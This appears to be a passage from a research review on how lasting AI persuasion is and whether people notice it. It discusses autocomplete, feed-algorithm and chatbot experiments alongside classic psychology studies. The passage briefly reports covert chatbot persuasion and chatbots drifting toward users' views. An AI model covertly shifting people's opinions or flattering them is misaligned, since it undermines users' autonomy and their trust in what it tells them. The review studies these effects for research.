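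Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's attitudes on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch had no detectable effect on which party they supported.

This is more than three times the covert effect in the UBI experiment, over a similar period. One likely reason is greater exposure. About half of the posts in the algorithmic feed were political, whereas the covert chatbot mentioned UBI in about one conversation in 30. The feed could also affect views on many issues at once.

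Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the political attitudes of people who had already been using it. This may be because they still saw posts from accounts the algorithm had led them to follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end of the study, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

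An influence can therefore outlast its source without anyone remembering the original posts, because it changes what people see next. But Gauthier and colleagues didn't observe anyone going through the whole sequence, because one group switched the algorithm on and a different group switched it off. Someone who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently from someone who had kept the default. A more direct test would switch the algorithm on for a group of people and later switch it off for a random half of them.

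## Why do some changes last and others fade?

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists were asking why some persuasion lasts. Their theories differ on whether it depends on how carefully people think about an argument, what they remember about its source, what they write, or what happens to them afterwards. Few AI experiments were designed to compare these explanations, so most of the evidence is indirect.

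### Thinking carefully about the arguments

The elaboration likelihood model began as an attempt to explain this difference in duration. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) describe two routes to a changed attitude. On the central route, a person carefully weighs the arguments. On the peripheral route, she gives the issue little thought and is persuaded by a simple cue, such as an expert speaker or the sheer number of arguments. Elaboration is how much careful thinking she does about the issue, which depends on whether she cares enough and is able to do it.

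Suppose a chatbot raises two residents' support for the car ban from 50 to 62. One checked each claim against what she knows about the town's traffic, while the other was impressed by how many statistics the chatbot gave. Petty and Cacioppo predict that the first resident's new attitude will last longer, affect her behaviour more and better withstand counterarguments. As she judged the claims, she repeatedly drew on what she already believed, which connected the new attitude to the rest of her knowledge and made it easier to recall. She may also feel more confident because she remembers thinking hard. The prediction applies to people who received the same message and changed by the same amount. With enough repetition, a change like the second resident's can also last.

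In the experiments with the ten-month follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI retained 14% of its effect and the human persuaders 5%. One might have expected the AI's effect to fade faster, since its messages could seem likely to produce the peripheral kind of change. The AI sent an average of 294 words per reply, in under a second, while elite competitive debaters averaged 54 words after about 95 seconds. The AI also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which may have left people little opportunity to evaluate each one.

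This is only weak evidence against the model. The follow-up was too imprecise to show whose effect faded faster, and nobody measured how carefully people had thought.

Conversations with more claims were more persuasive. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, which is the only one of these explanations that is clearly peripheral.

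Participants' ratings are mixed evidence of how carefully people considered what they were told. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment fell by only about 6, which suggests that people had been paying attention to the content. However, whether people thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People may still have thought hard about claims they had no way to check.

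A better test would use the same AI at both speeds and randomly assign it strong or weak arguments. Strong arguments should persuade people much more than weak ones if people are scrutinising what they read, but only slightly more if they are mostly responding to quantity. A follow-up could then show whether the effect lasted longer where people scrutinised the arguments more.

Other results are mixed. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, people came up with their own examples, and the effect had not shrunk after two weeks. That fits the model, but no comparison group had a less thoughtful version of the conversation. Talking with an AI seems to take more thought than reading a 200-word message, yet Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations kept a smaller share of their effect after a month than the message did.

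### Persuading yourself by writing

People who use an opinionated autocomplete help write the arguments that influence them. Cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning are different explanations of how this could change their attitudes.

Suppose Maya mildly opposes standardised tests, but her AI assistant favours them and the essay she writes with it mostly supports them. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, the conflict between her opinion and her essay makes her uncomfortable. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* traces this idea to the psychologist Leon Festinger, who argued that people are motivated to reduce such discomfort. Maya can't unwrite the essay, so she softens her opposition to the tests. If someone had ordered her to write it, she would have an excuse and should feel less conflict. The theory therefore predicts that people's attitudes change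 more when they choose to write against their own view (Sleegers, 2024, *When Replication Fails*).

Self-perception theory explains the change without discomfort. Maya works out what she thinks partly by looking at what she has done, much as an observer would. She has just written in favour of the tests, so she concludes that she can't be strongly against them. This should happen mostly when her earlier opinion was vague. Choice matters here too, because an essay written under orders is weak evidence of its author's opinions.

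According to the biased scanning explanation, writing makes Maya search for reasons on one side, and those reasons come to mind first when someone later asks for her opinion. The closest AI evidence comes from Bhat and colleagues, whose interviewees took ideas from the assistant and supported them with their own experiences. If this explanation is right, which reasons Maya thought about matters more than whether she chose her side.

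Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the classic test of dissonance across several laboratories in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Students who wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, which they opposed, changed their attitudes more than students who wrote a neutral essay. But students who were given a choice about writing it changed no more than students who weren't. All three theories predict the first result, although Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science that it tends to support the core of dissonance theory. The missing effect of choice counts against both dissonance and self-perception, so the replication fits biased scanning best, unless the students without a choice felt free to refuse anyway.

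An experiment could separate the three explanations in autocomplete. Researchers would first measure people's attitudes at least a week before the writing task. *Incidental mood state before dissonance induction affects attitude change* used a seven-day gap so that people's first answers wouldn't be fresh in their minds and make them resist changing. Participants would need moderate views, to leave room for movement in both directions. One group would write alone, and another would write with an assistant that opposed their view, knowing that they could refuse. Further groups would each change one thing about the second group's task:

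| Change to the task | Dissonance predicts | Self-perception predicts | Biased scanning predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant supports the writer's existing view | No shift | The view gets stronger | The view gets stronger |
| The writer has to argue the assistant's side | A smaller shift | A smaller shift | The same shift |
| The writer reads the suggestions and thinks of examples, but writes nothing | Little or no shift | Little or no shift | A shift |
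| After the essay, the writer lists what the other side would say | Little difference | Little difference | A smaller shift |

In the last task, Maya describes what other people would say, because if she listed her own doubts, she would then infer her opinion from having listed them.

Researchers could also measure discomfort, which only dissonance theory requires. *On the Characteristics of the Cognitive Dissonance State* had 130 students write essays for or against their own view of tuition fees and measured how they felt. The researchers excluded another 13 who refused to write, eight of them from the group asked to argue against their own view. An autocomplete experiment should keep following people who refuse, because they may be the hardest to persuade.

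If taking away the choice halved the effect that Jakesch and colleagues found, the experiment would again need around 1,600 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

In the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions still ended up closer to its position than people who wrote alone. This comparison wasn't randomised, so the suggestions may not have caused the difference. If they did, biased scanning is the easiest explanation, because these people hadn't put the assistant's words in their essays.

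A second survey a month later would show which kind of shift lasts. Petty and Cacioppo describe self-perception as a simple inference that requires little thought about the issue, so their model implies that a shift based on it should fade quickly. If Maya had thought of her own examples, the change should last longer, even though all the examples supported one side.

### Forgetting the source

Persuasion occasionally grows after the message has ended. During the Second World War, researchers found that an army propaganda film had a larger effect on American soldiers' opinions after nine weeks than after five days. They called this the sleeper effect, and proposed that it occurs because people discount a message from a source they distrust, then forget the source but remember the arguments.

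Later experiments complicated this, because people could often still name the source when asked. The researchers then suggested that the source and the message become separated in memory. A voter might remember, if asked, that a leaflet came from a lobby group, but no longer think of the group when the topic comes up.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets and found that, on average, messages people had reason to distrust held up better over time than the same messages from trusted sources. Agreement with the distrusted messages rose by 0.08 SD, while agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21 SD. This is called a relative sleeper effect. Agreement also rose by 0.08 SD among people who had seen no message, so the paper did not find an absolute sleeper effect on average, which would require a larger rise than in that group.

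The absolute effect appeared under narrower conditions:

- The arguments were convincing enough to persuade people on their own.
- The reason for distrust was strong enough to cancel most of that persuasion at first.
- People learned the reason after the message. If they learn it beforehand, they may ignore the arguments and have little to remember later.
- People were motivated and able to think about the arguments, for example because the issue affected them or they saw the message more than once.

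When people learned the reason for distrust after the message and were motivated or able to think, agreement later rose by about 0.25 SD. Waiting longer didn't make the effect larger. Agreement rose by 0.22 SD after a note that the message was false, but by only 0.02 SD when the source was untrustworthy. This difference may partly reflect timing rather than the type of warning, because the notes always came after the message, while most of the information about sources came before it. When people learned after the message that the source was untrustworthy, the estimated rise was 0.09 SD, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

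No AI study appears to have tested for a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive as people forget their reason for discounting it. The effect requires people to discount the message at first, and knowing that it came from an AI often doesn't make them do so. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written policy message with a label crediting an AI or a human expert, or with no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly affect how much people's attitudes changed.

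Some AI labels do weaken a message, though. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human. A test could therefore show one group strong arguments, then reveal that they came from an AI the group had good reason to distrust. Other groups would see the arguments without this information, or no arguments. Researchers would need to confirm that the disclosure reduced persuasion on the day, then check whether agreement in the first group rose more over the following weeks than in the group that saw no arguments.

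Identifying a sleeper effect requires a comparison with people who saw nothing. The persuasion index rose in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, which could look like a sleeper effect, but the index for the neutral conversations, which involved no persuasion, rose about 70% as much. The study also gave people no reason to distrust the chatbot, so it didn't create the conditions for a sleeper effect.

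### What happens after the conversation

The same change of mind could last in one setting and fade in another. After the chatbot persuades our resident to support the car ban, she returns to a family that drives everywhere and a street where the shopkeepers oppose the ban. She hears the arguments against it again, and supporting it may cause friction with her friends. If self-perception theory is right, her habits could also weaken her support, because she would take each drive into town as evidence that she likes driving there.

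Her memory may also bias her toward her old view. Petty and Cacioppo note that if people remember arguments for their own side better, their later thinking about the issue will be biased. A resident who had opposed the ban for years would have many old objections to remember, but replies from only one conversation.

Later experience can also strengthen a change. Petty and Cacioppo suggest that people who have voted for a candidate or bought a product may pay closer attention to information about their choice, which could turn a shallow preference into a lasting one. Similarly, people who followed new accounts because of X's algorithm kept seeing those accounts' posts in their chronological feeds.

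If surroundings matter most, persuasion should fade faster on issues people often hear debated, and among people whose friends disagree with their new view. If forgetting matters most, persuasion should fade even when nobody argues back, and a reminder of the original arguments should restore much of it. Researchers could test this by randomly sending participants rival arguments, reminders or nothing during the month after a conversation. The best evidence so far from AI studies comes from the experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, in which corrections reversed conspiracy beliefs that an AI had encouraged. This shows that counterarguments can undo a change, but not how much of the ordinary fading they cause.

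Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model also predicts that careful thought makes a change in view more resistant to rival arguments. People who thought carefully during the conversation should therefore lose less of the effect than people who did not, when both groups receive such arguments.

### When a change only seems to last

People may give the answer they think the researchers want, and do so again at the follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain differences that last for months. It is even less likely to explain the AI's lead over the human persuaders, because the researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to, although some may have guessed from the speed of the replies. The risk of such answers is greater after two weeks than after months, since many people will still remember what the study seemed to be about.

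The best protection is a follow-up that looks like a different study and includes the important question among many others. Kumkale and Albarracín found that about half of the sleeper-effect experiments that re-surveyed the same people did something like this, by changing the setting and telling participants the second session belonged to another study. Most AI follow-ups have instead openly invited people back.

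People may also remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent. A control group doesn't solve this problem, because if the treated group remembers answering 62 and the control group 52, the 10-point gap will remain even if the treated group no longer finds the argument convincing. Few people will remember a slider position after ten months, but many could after two weeks.

To rule this out, researchers can randomly divide each group in two, ask one half for their views straight after the conversation, and wait weeks before asking the other half. Nobody then has an earlier post-conversation answer to repeat. This requires a larger sample, because researchers can no longer compare the same person's answers at both times. Asking new questions on the same issue is an easier but weaker safeguard.

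Kumkale and Albarracín compared older studies that re-surveyed the same people with studies that surveyed different people, and follow-ups in similar settings with follow-ups in different ones. Neither comparison showed a significant difference in how the influence of discounted messages changed over time. This is somewhat reassuring, but the typical group had only 27 people, so the comparisons could have missed a moderate bias.

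Regression to the mean can look like persistence when researchers choose the direction of persuasion from a person's first answer. Suppose ratings of a moral scenario average 5 on a nine-point scale, with the same spread on both occasions, and people's answers two weeks apart correlate at 0.7. People who first answer 8 will average 7.1 two weeks later (5 + 0.7 × 3) without any persuasion. Now suppose a chatbot lowers their ratings from 8 to 7, but the effect disappears overnight. They will still average 7.1 two weeks later, so 90% of the change will appear to have lasted.

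A control group prevents this mistake if researchers use the same rule as in the chatbot group to decide which way the chatbot would have pushed each control participant, then measure how far the participant moved in that direction without it. Researchers can also take two ratings on different days before the conversation, using the first to choose the direction and the second as the baseline for measuring change. Most of the drift will then have happened before the conversation starts.

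## Can people tell that their view has changed?

To notice that their view has changed, people have to compare it with the one they held before. They rarely have a record of the earlier view, so they rely on memory, and they tend to reconstruct it from what they think now. Someone whom a chatbot has moved from 50 to 62 on the car ban may remember having been at about 60 all along. Psychologists showed this tendency decades ago in studies using essays and group discussions. Researchers who study AI have mostly asked instead whether people felt influenced, and the results have been mixed.

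### Remembering an old opinion

Bem and McConnell (1970), in *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena*, recorded students' opinions on how much control students should have over the courses their university offered. A week later the students wrote essays against their own side, and their attitudes moved towards what they had written. When the researchers asked them what their opinion had been the week before, their answers matched their new attitudes, and they were unaware that they had changed their minds.

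In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes*, Goethals and Reckman (1973) found the same after a discussion. High school students first gave their opinions on social issues, including bussing, which meant taking children to schools in other areas to reduce racial segregation. A week or two later, the researchers put students who agreed about bussing into small groups. Each group also included a student who secretly worked for the researchers and argued the other side.

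The researchers then asked everyone to recall their first answer, and warned them that they would check it against the original form. Most students who had favoured bussing now opposed it, and on average they recalled having opposed it from the start. Students who hadn't taken part in the discussion recalled their first answers accurately, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the error.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, measured how much of a change in their own beliefs people miss. They recruited 128 American students who had given a clear answer early in the semester on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to 11 weeks later, each student read a text of almost 2,000 words that argued for one side, chosen at random. The researchers told students in the instructions that the text would be one-sided. Afterwards, students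 rated their belief again, handed in the sheet and tried to recall their earlier answer.

The table gives the average ratings on a nine-point scale, where 1 is the strongest form of the student's original belief.

| | Start of semester | After reading | Start of semester, as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text opposed their belief | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Text supported their belief | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |

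Students who read the opposing text moved by 1.79 points, but their answers implied a move of only 0.44. Some of the movement was probably regression to the mean, since the researchers had selected people with strong first ratings. Comparing these students with those who read the supporting text removes most of this effect. The opposing text moved students 1.37 points more than the supporting text did, and they noticed 0.44 points of that, about a third. A second experiment with 117 students gave a similar share.

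Students who remembered the text better were no better at recalling their earlier belief. The method may have made students' recall look somewhat worse than it was, though, because they rated their current belief just before the recall question and could have used that rating as a starting point.

As Wolfe and Williams explain, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people usually recall an attitude by starting from what they think now and adjusting it according to how stable they assume such attitudes to be. For most opinions, this method is usually sensible over a few weeks, but it fails to reveal the change when someone has just been persuaded. It could also lead a person who expects chatbots to be powerful persuaders to remember a change that never took place.

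### Explaining one's own judgements

Even someone who notices a change may be wrong about its cause. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. People know what they think, but when asked why, they give an explanation that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only read about an experiment often guessed the same causes as the people who had taken part. This suggests that both groups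 relied on common assumptions about what influences people.

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller (1978) objected that participants couldn't see what the researchers could. A shopper makes one choice, while the effect of position appears only across many shoppers. She may truthfully say that the last pair of stockings felt softest, without knowing that she would have said the same of any pair in that position. Smith and Miller also thought Nisbett and Wilson's theory was hard to disprove, because if someone names the right cause, Nisbett and Wilson can say that she made a lucky guess from common assumptions.

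Most of the denials in the stocking study could also be correct. If position had no effect, each pair would have got about 25% of the choices. Position could have produced the observed pattern by changing the choices of about a fifth of the shoppers, so it may have made no difference to the other four-fifths. As with the autocomplete users who denied any influence, an average effect doesn't show which people are wrong.

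### Defending an answer one never gave

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided this problem by knowing what each person had actually chosen. They showed people pairs of photographed faces, asked which was more attractive, and then sometimes handed over the rejected photo as if it were the chosen one. Many people didn't notice the swap and explained why they had picked the photo they had in fact rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness.

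In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tried it with political opinions. In their first experiment, 140 people at Lund University in Sweden marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 policy statements, such as returning schools to state control. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read each answer aloud, and the other half also had to give their reasons. Anyone could correct an answer by pressing a button.

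Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers as their own, and 50% in a second experiment with 232 people. They were more likely to correct answers they had been confident about. People who did well on a short test of careful reasoning were better at spotting the changes, but people who described themselves as more involved in politics were not.

Everyone rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week. Only then did the researchers tell them about the trick. In the first experiment, ratings of the altered statements had moved 12.8 points out of 100 further towards the false answer than ratings of unaltered ones. A week later the difference was 4.6 points, or 36% of the original. In the second experiment it fell from 12.1 points to 7.3, which was 60% of the original.

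These averages include the answers that people had corrected, where their views hardly moved. When people had accepted a false answer, they took the opposite side of the issue from their original view about 70% of the time after a few minutes, and 41% to 47% of the time after a week. For unaltered statements, this happened at most 17% of the time.

Among accepted answers, giving reasons for the false answer moved people about 10 points further than only reading it out. Nobody had given them arguments, so those who gave reasons must have thought of their own. This fits the biased scanning explanation of why writing changes attitudes, though people might also have inferred their opinion from hearing themselves defend it.

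Some participants may have accepted an altered answer at first because they assumed they had misread the scale or didn't want to argue with the experimenter. Neither reason easily explains why their ratings still differed a week later. A chatbot that wrongly summarised a user's earlier opinion might have a similar effect, but participants in the study saw what looked like their own mark on a screen, which is harder to doubt than a chatbot's summary.

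People can detect more changes with help. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the experiment with faces. For some choices, a trained interviewer first guided people through a detailed description of how they had chosen, and they detected 80% of the swaps in these cases. Poor awareness may therefore partly reflect how little attention people normally pay to their own choices, not just a fixed limit on what they can know.

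### Unseen bias, unseen change and denied influence

When researchers say people were unaware of an AI's influence, they may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own test.

| Finding | What researchers ask | What they check the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Not seeing bias | Was the AI balanced? | Independent ratings of what the AI wrote |
| Not seeing change | What did you think before? | The rating the person gave at the time |
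| Denying influence | Did the AI affect your view? | The difference between randomly assigned groups |

The students who read about spanking knew that their text was one-sided but still missed most of the change in their own belief. Conversely, someone might know that an AI assistant has changed her mind about standardised tests but wrongly think it gave her a fair account of both sides.

The autocomplete studies mainly tested whether people noticed bias and acknowledged being influenced. The eight-week experiment on universal basic income tested only whether people sensed bias or an attempt to persuade them.

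### Early evidence on ChatGPT's moral advice

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested whether people deny that advice has influenced them. The researchers ran the experiment in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Participants read a screenshot of advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. They then judged a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one version, someone can save the five by diverting the trolley towards one person, and in the other, by pushing a stranger into its path. All the advice came from ChatGPT, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a human moral adviser.

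The advice changed people's judgements whichever source they believed it came from. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it, while only 67% said this of other participants.

What people said they would have decided without the advice is better evidence than the 80% figure, which doesn't prove on its own that anyone was wrong. Suppose 60% of those advised to make the sacrifice approve of it, compared with 40% of those advised against it. If people could accurately discount the advice's influence, both groups would report about the same original view, perhaps 50% in favour. In the experiment, the two groups' reported original views still differed according to the advice they had read. When people knew the advice came from ChatGPT, this difference wasn't measurably smaller than the one between their actual judgments. The people who admitted some influence therefore didn't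 correct for it enough to remove the effect.

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion, but the people who remembered the advice may be those it influenced most. Participants also didn't judge the dilemma before reading the advice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed a change in a view they already held.

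### Felt and measured influence in recent studies

Recent experiments allow a closer comparison because participants give a rating before seeing the AI's contribution. In *First Impressions*, for example, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 Americans judge four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog lead. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and a third time after seeing the other source. The researchers measured each source's influence as the change in rating right after it appeared, and asked participants to rank the sources by helpfulness.

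In about two-thirds of cases, people gave the higher rank to whichever had moved their rating more, the reviews or the AI summary. In 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews higher although the AI summary had moved them more. The opposite happened in only about 5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. That is plausible, but helpfulness and influence are different things. A shopper could know that the summary had put her off a camera and still find the reviews more helpful because they explained what had gone wrong with it. AI summaries also had much more influence when people saw them first. If the reviews then confirmed the summary, they would have had less effect on the shopper's rating, even if she relied on them to be sure. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis.

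In another experiment, people did report more influence when the AI influenced them more. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned to it, and then ranked them again. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their job, income, age and values. In this half, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the rest. This half also moved further towards the AI's ranking.

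People whose AI used these details also said it had influenced them more. But they didn't rate it as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent, so a company that only asked users whether they trusted its AI would have missed the difference. People who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it, even though they rated its advice as less correct.

These investors had an unusually easy task because the AI openly recommended a ranking, and the screen showed it beside their own first ranking during the conversation. They didn't have to recall an old opinion after several weeks, as the students in Wolfe and Williams's study did. The result compares group averages, so it doesn't show how well each investor could judge the size of the AI's influence.

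In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people discussed policy questions with an AI for about ten minutes, and 44% said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. A smaller share of autocomplete users, 20% to 34%, acknowledged some influence in 2023, perhaps because people expect a discussion to affect their opinions and don't expect a typing aid to. But it isn't possible to tell from the 44% figure alone whether the people who said yes were the ones whose views had changed.

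People can also underestimate how far an AI's stated position has moved. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports that chatbots shifted towards their users' opinions, and that the users noticed a much smaller shift than the researchers measured. A user who misses the shift may take the chatbot's agreement as independent support for her view.

In the long follow-ups of persuasive conversations, researchers could test whether people notice lasting change by asking them to recall their first rating. Researchers should randomly assign people to do this before or after giving a current rating, because giving that rating may affect what they recall. The control group would show how much people misremember when no one has tried to persuade them.

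## Can people remember which ideas came from an AI?

Someone who notices that her view has changed will probably look for the cause among her reasons. Memory experiments suggest that if her best argument for a car ban came from a chatbot, she may think she came up with it herself, especially if she has since put it into her own words.

### How people work out where an idea came from

According to the source monitoring framework, which the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues set out in 1993, people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because memories don't have labels naming their sources. Johnson and Mitchell, in *Source Monitoring*, explain that memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of mental effort. So someone who remembers working hard to come up with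 an idea will tend to conclude that it was her own. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of a person who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and decides she must have heard it on the radio.

People usually make these judgements quickly and without noticing. They can also check a memory more slowly against other things they know. For example, a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party must be wrong if Frank was out of town that week. Johnson and Mitchell note that people are more likely to check like this when a mistake would have serious consequences.

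People misremember where an idea came from more often when two sources are similar or when they were paying attention to something else. Both are likely when someone writes with an AI. Its suggestions are about the same topic as her own sentences, often appear in the same document, and arrive while she is thinking about what to write next. AI text is also easy to read, and people can mistake that ease for a sign that they wrote the words themselves, according to research cited in *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026).

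### Claiming other people's ideas

People sometimes mistake a remembered idea for a new one of their own, which psychologists call cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. In the classic 1989 experiment, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups of four students take turns naming examples of categories such as sports and musical instruments. Each student then tried to list only their own examples. According to The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014), 75% listed at least one of someone else's. When the students had to think of new examples, 70% repeated at least one from earlier.

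The 75% figure is the share of students who made at least one mistake, which makes the error sound more common than it was. An account from Southern Methodist University describes four answers in each of four categories, so each student had 16 chances to make a mistake. If the mistakes were independent, an error rate of about 8% per answer would be enough for three-quarters of students to make at least one. Students also had to fill every space (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016, *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*), so some may have written down answers they doubted.

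People make similar errors with a machine. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in a puzzle. They later claimed the partner's words as their own substantially more often than Brown and Murphy's students had claimed each other's examples.

Vanity doesn't seem to be the main reason people mistake others' ideas for their own. Hollins and colleagues had people work in pairs and asked some of them to recall their partner's ideas instead of their own. These people made more errors than those recalling their own ideas, crediting their partner with ideas they had come up with themselves.

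What people do with an idea after hearing it strongly affects whether they remember whose it was. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had groups of four students think of unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. Straight afterwards, the students wrote down three improvements to some of the ideas, pictured others in use, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, the researchers asked them to recall only their own original ideas and told them not to guess.

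Of the ideas students listed as their own, 16% of those nobody had worked on further had come from someone else, compared with about 36% of those that had been improved. In a second experiment, with ideas for improving the students' university and city, the figures were 27% and 41%. Picturing ideas helped students remember their own about as much as improving them did, but it didn't lead them to claim more of other people's. It made no difference whether students improved an idea for their own use or for an older person's.

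Perfect and Stark conclude that people mistake the effort of improving an idea for the effort of coming up with it. Each experiment had fewer than 30 students, but the result matches a series of earlier experiments by the same researchers, including one in which people still made the error when offered money to avoid it. Many people use chatbots this way, taking an idea from one and then developing it themselves.

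### A week after working with a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues tested whether 184 adults in the United States and Britain could remember which ideas came from an AI. Each person received eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and gave five ideas for each problem, with one to three keywords per idea. They worked alone on half of the problems and used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for the rest. When they used the chatbot, they could fill in answers only by copying its text.

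They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and copying from the chatbot. This produced four combinations, since the idea and the sentence could each come from either the person or the AI.

About six days later, everyone saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether the idea and the sentence had each been their own or had come with AI support, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Fewer than 10% had guessed beforehand that the second session would test their memory of their earlier work, so few are likely to have kept notes.

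The table shows the researchers' estimates from a statistical model.

| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Confidence about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 85 | 91.5% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 79 | 89.2% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80 | 80.0% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 80 | 79.0% |

When people had written up the AI's idea in their own words, they claimed the idea as their own more than 60% of the time. In these cases, they were about as confident in their answers as in the other cases involving AI, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

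At the end, participants estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. They were mildly overconfident, overestimating their scores by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. But people who thought they had done well at identifying the sources of ideas had not clearly done better than the others.

Using AI also made the work itself less memorable. People recognised about 98% of the solutions they had produced entirely alone, compared with 88% of those they had taken entirely from the chatbot. This fits an old finding that people remember what they produce better than what they read.

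### Why people did worse than guessing

There were two possible answers, so people who remembered nothing and guessed at random would have been right half of the time. Participants were right 37.7% of the time, so something biased them towards the wrong answer.

The most likely explanation is that people judged whose idea it was from the sentence about it, since the second session never showed the original keywords. If they had written the sentence, it sounded like them, and many apparently concluded that the idea was theirs too. The same inference would explain why people credited the AI with their own ideas 36% of the time when the AI had written them up.

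The researchers used a second model to separate remembering from guessing. It estimates how often people recognised a solution, how often they then remembered its source, and which source they favoured when they guessed. By this estimate, people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When they guessed, they leaned slightly towards crediting themselves for ideas (57%) and the AI for sentences (60%).

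But that model can't explain the worst result. It treats ideas and sentences separately, so it assumes that who wrote the sentence doesn't affect how people guess about the idea. If people remembered the source of 39% of the AI's ideas and had a 43% chance of guessing "AI" for the rest, they should have been right about roughly 65% of them, including those they had written up themselves. Zindulka and colleagues had tried to model the answers about ideas and sentences together, but that version didn't reproduce how closely the two were linked.

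A rough calculation from the table shows how much who wrote the sentence could affect where people think the idea came from. Suppose people remember the source equally often for their own ideas and the AI's, and otherwise guess. When people wrote the sentence themselves, the accuracy figures fit if they remembered the idea's source 30% of the time and guessed "my own" in 89% of the remaining cases. When the AI wrote the sentence, the figures fit if they remembered 43% of the time and guessed "AI" in 63% of the rest.

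On this reading, the 92.4% score for work done entirely alone overstates how well people remember the source. Someone with no memory of the source who always answered "I did it myself" would score 100% on that work and 0% on the AI's ideas. Much of the difference between 92.4% and 37.7% could therefore come from people giving that answer by default. Even so, the calculation implies that in more than half of cases, people have no real memory of the idea's source.

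### Forgetting or a sensible inference?

It is reasonable to infer the source of an idea from the style of a sentence. *Source memory for advertisements* describes a similar inference, in which people may decide they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. Such inferences work well when people's expectations are accurate. Before chatbots, someone who found a sentence in her own style in an old document could usually assume she had at least chosen the idea, even if she had borrowed it from a book.

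The experiment was designed to make the assumption useless, because about half of the sentences people had written themselves were about the AI's ideas. In everyday work, its accuracy depends on how people use AI. It will work well for someone who mostly asks a chatbot to tidy up her prose, provided she remembers that she works that way, but it will mislead someone who asks for five suggestions and writes up the best one.

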